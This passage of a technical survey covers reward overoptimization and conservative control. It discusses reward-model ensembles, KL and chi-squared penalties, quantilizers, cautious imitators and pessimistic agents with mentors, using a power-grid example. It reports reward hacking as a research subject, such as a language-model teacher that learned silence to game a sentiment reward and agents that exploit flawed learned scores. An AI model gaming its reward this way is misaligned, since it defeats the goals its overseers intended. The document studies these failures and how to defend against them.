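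The experiments compared three ways to combine the five scores. Taking the mean ignores disagreement among them. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest of the five scores for each answer. Uncertainty weighting subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean. Worst-case scoring is more cautious than maximin over the five ensemble members, because a different member can supply the lowest score for each answer. Maximin instead judges a whole policy by the one member that gives it the lowest average score. Robust planning is similarly more cautious when it chooses the worst model separately for each action.

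In one set of tests, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one with the highest score. This sampling method approximates a quantilizer. When some labels were reversed, averaging the five reward models' scores led to overoptimization, but worst-case scoring and uncertainty weighting did not. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with some labels reversed.

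In the other tests, the team trained the language model by reinforcement learning. Worst-case scoring across a set of reward models reduced overoptimization but did not stop it alone. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it while barely lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the score noticeably.

These conditions favoured an ensemble. The labels all came from one neural network, and the errors the team added were random, so the five models had no consistent human bias to learn. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later found that three output layers on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models. Sharing a network saves computation, but the result also suggests that the separate models were not very different from each other.

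### Errors that every reward model shared

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements for two of their three tasks, which were answering questions helpfully, summarizing Reddit posts and writing news summaries that agree with their sources. They also made their ensembles more diverse by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

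The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but that accuracy did not determine how they would rate unusual answers. When two models with different pretraining were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time on the first two tasks.

An ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than one whose members shared a pretraining run, as Coste's did. When the largest reward models chose among 64 summaries, the ensemble from different runs picked a summary that beat the original language model's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for the ensemble from a shared run and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. The ensemble figures use the mean of the five members' scores. Using the lowest score, as a strict worst-case planner would, was usually a little worse.

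The next table shows how the ensemble and the KL penalty interacted in reinforcement learning on the helpfulness task. An even larger reward model produced the scores after training.

| KL weight | Single small model | Ensemble of small models | Single large model | Ensemble of large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.20 |
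| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.55 |

With a strong penalty, the ensemble makes almost no difference, and every score is low because the language model can hardly change. As the penalty weakens, results get worse much sooner with the single small reward model than with the small ensemble, though even the ensemble's score falls at the weakest penalty. Large reward models can be optimized much further before results get worse, so a strong penalty mostly just lowers their performance.

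Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that no ensemble corrected. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 percent in the human data to roughly 50 percent. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalize, which is also how M1 and M2 fail on plan E.

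The likely reason is that networks trained on the same data extrapolate in similar ways. An ensemble's members may disagree about close cases near their training data but agree about something far outside it. This is consistent with earlier work by Gleave and Irving. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), they found that having people label the answers on which an ensemble disagreed was no better than having them label answers chosen at random.

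A better formula for combining the scores would not solve this. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, worst-case scoring and uncertainty weighting are all special or approximate cases of one score,

−β · log( average of exp(−r/β) ),

where r is the reward under each member. A large β gives roughly the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. Suppose four members score an answer at 8 and one at −2. The mean is 6, the lowest score is −2, and β = 4 gives about 3.3. If all five members wrongly score the answer at 8, the formula gives 8 for every β.

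Enlarging the ensemble has the same limitation, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between members. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how fast an average over reward models converges as their number grows, which helps explain why ensembles reduce reward hacking.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that reasoning models trained conservatively on fixed data are more prone to reward hacking when developers continue to train them online. It models the harm as a power of the strength of the earlier conservatism. If the exponent is above 1, each further increase in conservatism does more harm than the last, so a moderate setting is best. This risk applies only to controllers that keep learning after deployment.

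### Which divergence to penalize

A penalty for leaving the base distribution can work even when the members of an ensemble agree, but its success depends on what it measures. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* for two changes to the KL penalty that language model developers use.

The first change is to compare the states a policy reaches as well as its choices in each state. For example, an insulin controller can give slightly less insulin than usual at every step. Each choice looks normal, so a penalty on individual choices stays small. But after many steps the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range, and a penalty on how often the controller visits each state grows large. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on individual choices can guarantee a minimum change in true reward over many steps.

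The second change is to use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ²(π‖γ) = Σ γ(a) · ( π(a)/γ(a) − 1 )²,

which punishes large density ratios much more than KL does. For a quantilizer it equals 1/q − 1, so q = 0.2 gives 4. The same formula applies to whole distributions of states and actions.

The reason for using χ² is another worst-case argument. Suppose a designer knows only the standard deviation σ of the scoring error under the base distribution. Selection can then make the average error worse by at most σ · √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If r is the correlation between the estimated and true scores under the base distribution, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound calls for a penalty of

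(standard deviation of the estimates) · √(1 − r²) · √χ².

The square root of 1 − r² is about 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and about 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5. On the power grid, M2's estimates have a correlation of only 0.07 with the true values, so the formula gives almost the full penalty. But if plan E happens to be missing from the operators' record, the correlation is exactly 1 and the formula gives no penalty.

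Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. In one, a traffic simulation, the estimated score rewards average speed, so automated cars trained without restrictions learn to block the on-ramps to keep the motorway clear. The table gives true rewards for four of the settings; those for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Setting | No penalty | Base policy | KL on choices | χ² on states and choices | Trained on the true reward |
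|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all four experiments, policies trained without a penalty did far worse than the base policy, and staying close to the base policy prevented this. For traffic and insulin, the χ² penalty also kept about 85 percent of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, it kept only about 11 percent, apparently because good policies there were very different from the base policy.

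In the fifth setting, language model training, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with KL. A chatbot that answers once makes a single choice, so penalizing states is equivalent to penalizing choices. The gains were larger in tasks with many steps, which resemble running a grid.

These results somewhat overstate how well each penalty would work in practice, because the table shows each type only at the strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward to choose that strength would not need the penalty.

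### A planner that searches against a learned score

Bakshi and Bose (2026) study a setting closer to a controller's in *Goodhart in the Planner*. Their simulated robots have a policy copied from demonstrations. At each moment, a planner generates 256 variations on what that policy would do over the next 20 steps and scores them with a model trained on preference labels. It then acts on an average of the plans, weighted towards those with high scores. A harder search puts more weight on the top plans. In the main tests, the planner used the true dynamics, so only the scores could mislead it.

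The tasks in the table below are making a cheetah robot run, opening a drawer, and sliding a plate. The cautious ensemble subtracts one standard deviation from the mean of five scores.

| Planner | Cheetah | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 412 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, one scorer | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
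| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Hard search, χ² rule on the ensemble mean | 485 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Calibrated χ² rule | 357 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Hard search, true scores | 980 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

Searching with true scores beats the copied policy on all these tasks, but hard search with a learned score does much worse than not searching, so the problem is not search itself. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the cautious ensemble recovers most of the lost performance, because the planner had been finding states on which the scorers disagreed. With human labels, the ensemble hardly helps, and the drawer opens in only one run out of ten.

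The human labels were mostly accurate but incomplete. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips, called 55 of them ties, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the rest. But the planner had to choose between nearly equal plans, and the ties didn't show which was better. All five scorers had learned from the same labels, so they all lacked this information. When Bakshi and Bose labeled every pair by its true ranking, hard search opened the drawer in six runs out of ten.

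Across the tasks, disagreement within the ensemble understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Accuracy on held-out labels was no better at revealing errors. One scorer judged 88 percent of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own proposals barely correlated with the proposals' true values (correlation 0.07).

The calibrated rule addresses this by testing the scorer where the planner will use it. Someone ranks the two proposals in each of 100 pairs generated by the planner, and the share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way gives an estimate of the correlation r. The planner then optimizes for the worst case under errors of the corresponding size, with a χ² penalty like Laidlaw's. If the estimated correlation is zero or negative, the planner doesn't search. This happened every time in the drawer experiment with human labels.

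This rule was the safest of those tested, but the copied policy still did better on every task in the table, so search was not worthwhile. The rule's 100 rankings came from the true rewards, which a deployed robot would not have. When the researcher who had labelled the training data supplied the rankings instead, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs, because the check missed the same errors as the scorer. A correction for ties raised this to all ten.

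Bakshi and Bose also find less difference between the divergences than the work of Laidlaw and colleagues might suggest. At the same distance from the base distribution, exponential weights (which correspond to a KL penalty) and χ² weights gave similar true returns. The χ² rule helped mainly by staying closer to the base distribution. At least in this kind of planner, how far the controller moves may therefore matter more than how that distance is measured.

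Soft selection can also be too strong for the accuracy of its scorer. In a simpler test, the robot drew N noisy copies of the base action and took the one with the highest score, which corresponds roughly to q = 1/N. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, choosing the best of 16 earned 530 on the drawer task, while a single noisy action without selection earned 755. With 2,000 pairs, selection helped at every N tested.

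The best result came when Bakshi and Bose spent half of a 500-label budget on situations that the planner itself had produced. Hard search with the cautious ensemble then earned 975 on the drawer task, more than the copied policy. The ensemble could protect against errors in situations where training had led its members to make different predictions.

Bakshi and Bose also ran the planner with learned dynamics. It still earned 1,013 on the drawer task with true scores, but hard search with learned scores earned 650. In this test, wrong values did much more harm than wrong dynamics. The work needs replication because most figures come from ten runs, the tasks are simulated, and Bakshi and Bose used Anthropic's Claude for the code, derivations and text, which they say they reviewed in full.

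### Infra-Bayesian agents and quantilizers

No published experiment seems to compare an infra-Bayesian agent with a quantilizer. Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on slot machines such as the trap bandit and on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilizer in a grid of tiles. The two kinds of agent have no task in common, so their scores can't be compared.

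Researchers could make a useful comparison with fairly little effort by adding a third arm to the trap bandit. This arm would usually give a high reward but have a rare catastrophic loss that none of the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses allow. The quantilizer would get a base distribution that gives both dangerous arms low probability. The infra-Bayesian agent should avoid the trap that it has a hypothesis for and pull the third arm until the loss occurs. The quantilizer should occasionally pull both dangerous arms, with q limiting how often. Researchers could then vary the base probability of these arms to find how good the demonstrations must be for the quantilizer to do better than the infra-Bayesian agent.

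## Combining worst-case evaluation with soft selection

Maximin always chooses plan E, and a quantilizer that averages the two grid models chooses plan D far too often. Because the two rules fail on different plans, a designer can combine them, using the lower expectation to score plans and the base distribution to limit how much the scores change the controller's behaviour.

### The procedure

1. Build the credal set and test it on data held back from the fitting.
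2. Discard every plan that violates the safety specification under any member of the set.
3. Score each remaining plan by its lower expectation.
4. Quantilize on that score, sampling from the top fraction q of the base distribution.
5. Verify the randomized policy itself, as well as the plans it may draw.

Steps 3 and 4 are easiest to see without the discard step. The lower expectations rank the plans in the order E, C, B, A, D. With q = 0.2, the controller chooses C 75 percent of the time, B 20 percent and E 5 percent, so its true value is

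0.75 · 7 + 0.20 · 5 + 0.05 · (−100) = 1.25.

| Rule | Chance of D | Chance of E | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the operators | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Maximin | 0 | 1 | −100 |
| Quantilize on the average, q = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.75 |
| Quantilize on the worst case, q = 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Quantilize on the average, q = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Quantilize on the worst case, q = 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.42 |

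The worst-case score excludes D, because D's value is −10 under M2, but it ranks E first. Only the limit on density ratios restricts E, keeping its probability to at most five times its base probability at q = 0.2 and twice at q = 0.5.

The combination does better than either rule alone, but it beats imitation only if q is above about 0.41. The best setting is q = 0.96, which earns 3.70. This is the same q as in the earlier calculation with M2's values, because those values are also the lower expectations.

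If the discard step is added with a specification that forbids any plan with a negative value under any model, it removes D. A controller that imitates the operators on the other four plans then also earns 3.70. On this grid, the benefit comes from removing one bad plan, and favouring high scores among the rest reduces value.

Discarding plans that fail the specification also makes the remaining plans more likely. If the plans that pass hold a share s of the base probability, quantilizing among them can make a plan 1/(s · q) times as likely as before. Suppose the specification requires at least 6 points under every model. Only C and E pass, so s is 0.16. Sampling from the top fifth of C and E makes E about 31 times as likely as it is under the operators' choices and earns about −26 points. The designer should therefore measure q against the original base distribution. If s is smaller than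 the intended q, no policy can satisfy both the specification and the 1/q limit, and the controller should hand the decision to a person.

### Verifying the mixture

The controller runs a lottery over plans, and the worst case of a lottery can be better than the average of its plans' worst cases. For any policy π,

min over m of Σ π(p) · V(p, m) ≥ Σ π(p) · [ min over m of V(p, m) ].

On the right side, each plan can have a different worst model, while on the left side the same model must apply to all the plans. This is why tossing a coin between blue and yellow helped with Ellsberg's urn.

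Scoring plans separately therefore gives a valid lower bound but can miss good hedges. To find them, a designer can search directly for the policy with the best worst case among those whose density ratios are at most 1/q. When the set has finitely many corners, this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. However, hedging improves only the average. On the five-plan grid, the two sides are equal because no plan does better under M2 than under M1.

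The verifier's figure still excludes anything missing from the models. The verifier certifies 6.80 for q = 0.2 and 5.64 for q = 0.5. Subtracting the allowance for hidden costs, ε/q with ε = 1.11, lowers these to 1.25 and 3.42, which equal the true values because plan E carries the whole hidden cost. A certificate should show the figure both before and after the subtraction, since only the first follows from the models.

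### When the base distribution is itself a model

So far we have assumed that the base distribution is what operators actually do. In practice, a controller will usually sample from a learned imitator, which can be wrong about people just as a world model can be wrong about the grid. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that such errors can make a KL limit ineffective.

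Training penalizes the imitator for giving low probability to things people do, but much less for giving some probability to things they never do. Suppose the operators would never choose plan E, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 percent because 300 days without E are too few to rule it out. Choosing E 1 percent of the time then adds nothing to a policy's KL divergence from the imitator, but makes its KL divergence from the operators infinite.

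The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the people it has watched and gives a model with an n-bit program a prior weight of 2^(−n). A reinforcement learning agent then maximizes a utility function U while staying close to the imitator. Once some event happens for the first time, there is a policy that achieves any value v below the best attainable one, and its KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

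d + K(U) + K(event) + K(v · ξ).

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes a given object, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound covers the rest of the agent's lifetime.

The proof pairs each model of human behaviour with a twin that agrees with it until the event and then searches for a policy with high utility. The twin's program is longer by at most the sum above, so its prior weight is smaller by a limited factor. The two make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it can separate them. If the extra code took 20 bits, the twins would hold at least about a millionth of the models' combined weight, and the agent could switch to the twins' behaviour with a KL divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Real programs would be longer, but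 the limit on the divergence still wouldn't depend on how safe the people were.

More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

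A quantilizer is less vulnerable to the switch than a KL limit. If the imitator assigns the switch a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer over whole lifetimes with q = 0.1 makes it with a probability of at most one in 100,000 per lifetime. But the quantilizer's expected harm is now capped at ten times the imitator's expected harm instead of ten times the operators', and nobody can measure the imitator's harm in situations that haven't come up yet.

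### A teacher that learned to say nothing

In the paper's experiment, a language model played a teacher in a written conversation, and a second program rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The open model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the base policy. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each episode of 256 tokens (word fragments), which its architecture ensured it could not exceed.

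With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of the nats this required in the first few turns, after which the base model assigned silence a higher probability. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost the whole budget on the same change and succeeded only part of the time. Lengthening the conversations without changing the total budget left empty replies about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20.

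A budget of 10 nats is enough to raise the probability of a behaviour from one in 22,000 to certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations. If they are right, the agent ended up further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, preferred the base model's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 percent of paired comparisons.

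The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent diverging once to move an imitator into a simple, inhuman pattern, silence. But it includes no unprecedented event, and silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal. There were also only seven runs, three at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because the agent had learned too little. For a grid controller, the most useful finding is that small allowances for divergence at each step can add up to enough for a permanent change, so a designer should limit the total over a deployment.

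### An imitator that assumes the worst

The remedy applies worst-case reasoning to the model of people. The controller keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still plausible, using the same rule that selects theories for Bengio's guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the controller asks a person for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced this imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and proved that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is bounded.

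For example, two models of the operators might both fit the record:

| Plan | First model | Second model | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person | – | – | 0.06 |

If the correct model is in the plausible set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the operators do. Any policy whose KL divergence from the imitator is within a given limit is therefore within the same limit of the operators. Similarly, a quantilizer that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator does also makes none more than 1/q times as likely as the operators do. With q = 0.2 and worst-case scores, the controller in this example chooses C 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, for a true value of 6.2. It avoids E only because one plausible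 model gives E zero probability, which a real designer couldn't count on.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble could approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. Their reluctance is reasonable, because the models in reward-model ensembles share errors. Requests for help can also be frequent. The theory guarantees that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over time, which would allow a probability of 1/√t at step t, or about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps.

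### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines worst-case planning with deference to a human mentor. The agent keeps its most probable world models, enough to cover a fraction β of the total posterior probability, and plans by maximin, choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. At each step, it also samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates the value the mentor would achieve. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

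In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The safety theorem is about events that have never happened. If the true world model has prior weight w, the agent is the first to cause a given event with probability at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where c is smaller for events that are harder to describe.

The proof uses a pessimistic copy of the true world, identical to it until the event happens and worth zero afterward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the copy from the true world, so the copy stays among the top models if β is close enough to 1. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent picks another plan or defers. Designers don't have to think of the event in advance, because the set of models includes such a copy for every event up to a chosen level of computational complexity.

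This looks like the enlarged set in which any plan may fail, where maximin could not choose between plans. Here the mentor's actions break the tie, because once the mentor has done something and rewards have continued, the agent can rule out the models in which doing it ends all reward. The mentor's record therefore determines which actions are open to the agent, much as a base distribution does.

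But the agent needs only a precedent, regardless of how often the mentor took the action. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. That is an improvement here, but it means that the density ratio between the agent's actions and the mentor's has no limit. The agent may repeatedly take an action that the mentor took only once and that happened to go well.

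The constants are also discouraging. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, 95 percent assurance about one event requires β = 0.9999995, though Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor-led operation would raise w. The agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and the set must include the true world. The performance results also do not establish how long learning takes.

### Aiming for a target

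A controller can also avoid extremes by pursuing a goal that doesn't require maximizing anything. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the agent several measures of outcome and a convex set of acceptable values for their expected totals. The set can express an ordinary target, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most a euro each, or limits on the probabilities of good and bad events.

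At each step the agent picks one action freely and mixes in others that bring the expected total back into the acceptable set. With a target of 5 points on the grid and M2's values, it could choose plan C, worth 7, a third of the time and plan A, worth 4, the rest of the time. If its free choice were E, it would run E one time in seven and earn about −11 on average in the true world. A target therefore makes the agent less likely to run E but does not rule it out.

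When several actions are adequate, the agent can choose among them on safety grounds. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions close to a default policy learned from people, as measured by KL divergence, and avoiding states from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. They also consider choosing randomly among adequate actions a safeguard, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. As with a quantilizer, this holds only if harmful actions are rare in the distribution the agent samples from.

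Their algorithm is efficient, but it assumes that the transition probabilities are known and that the agent never returns to an earlier state. It also guarantees meeting the target under only one model, rather than under every member of a credal set, so a designer would have to extend the method before using it in step 4.

### Quantilizing over many steps

Kosoy has also studied quantilizers for Markov decision processes whose states have hidden costs. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proves that an algorithm can find the exact best quantilizing policy in polynomial time if future rewards are discounted at a constant rate. Soft selection over many steps is therefore not much harder to compute than ordinary planning, at least with known dynamics and a manageable number of states.

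She has also outlined an assistant that quantilizes over short stretches. The user keeps reporting their chances of succeeding at a task and of failing soon if they carry on alone. The assistant repeatedly samples a short manoeuvre from those the user might make anyway, favouring ones that raise the reported chance of success. The danger is that a manoeuvre could corrupt the reports, which counts as failure. If the user puts the chance of failing soon at 0.1 percent and q is 0.1, the chance of corruption during that stretch is at most 1 percent.

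This is an attractive way to obtain ε, because the person who supplies the base distribution also supplies the estimate. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* objects that the scheme needs people whose stated chances of success are well calibrated. An operator who had never seen a cascade would report too low a risk, and the assistant would set q too low as a result.

### What a reviewer should check

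A reviewer who must approve this kind of controller can't redo the modelling, but can require certain records and refuse approval if those records show particular faults.

| Part | What the designer must document | What should block approval |
|---|---|---|
| Credal set | The source of each model, the components the models share, and forecasts against results on held-back days | Average results below the lower expectation, overall or for any plan the controller favours |
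| Specification | The share s of base probability that passes | A share smaller than q |
| Base distribution | Whose choices it records, over how long, with every accident and near miss | An accident rate that exceeds the permitted rate once multiplied by 1/q |
| Imitator, if there is one | How it behaves in unfamiliar situations, and when it asks for help | Plausible models of the operators that disagree about a favoured plan, with no handover to a person |
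| Choice of q | The value of ε, the evidence for it, and the guarantee at several values of q, including 1 | A guarantee no better than that of imitation or of leaving the controller off |
| Sampling | The length of the plans it draws, and who can ask for another draw | Repeated steps or draws that the density ratio doesn't account for |

The last row is easy to overlook. If an engineer or another program can draw five plans from a quantilizer with q = 0.2 and keep the best, a plan can be up to 25 times as likely as it would be if the operators chose.

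For every plan that the controller will choose much more often than people do, the reviewer should also ask for the forecast and the result from each recorded use. On the example grid, this would be enough to show that the models are wrong, because three years of records would contain about eleven days of plan E, each with a forecast of at least 11 and a result of −100. The designer would then have to add cascades to the models and start again.

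A rarer failure, one that happens under the operators once in 10,000 days, would probably not appear in a three-year record. If the days are independent, a clean record of that length can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that a controller with q = 0.5 would cause two serious failures a year. If the public can't accept that many, the reviewer should withhold approval until there is better evidence about the base distribution.
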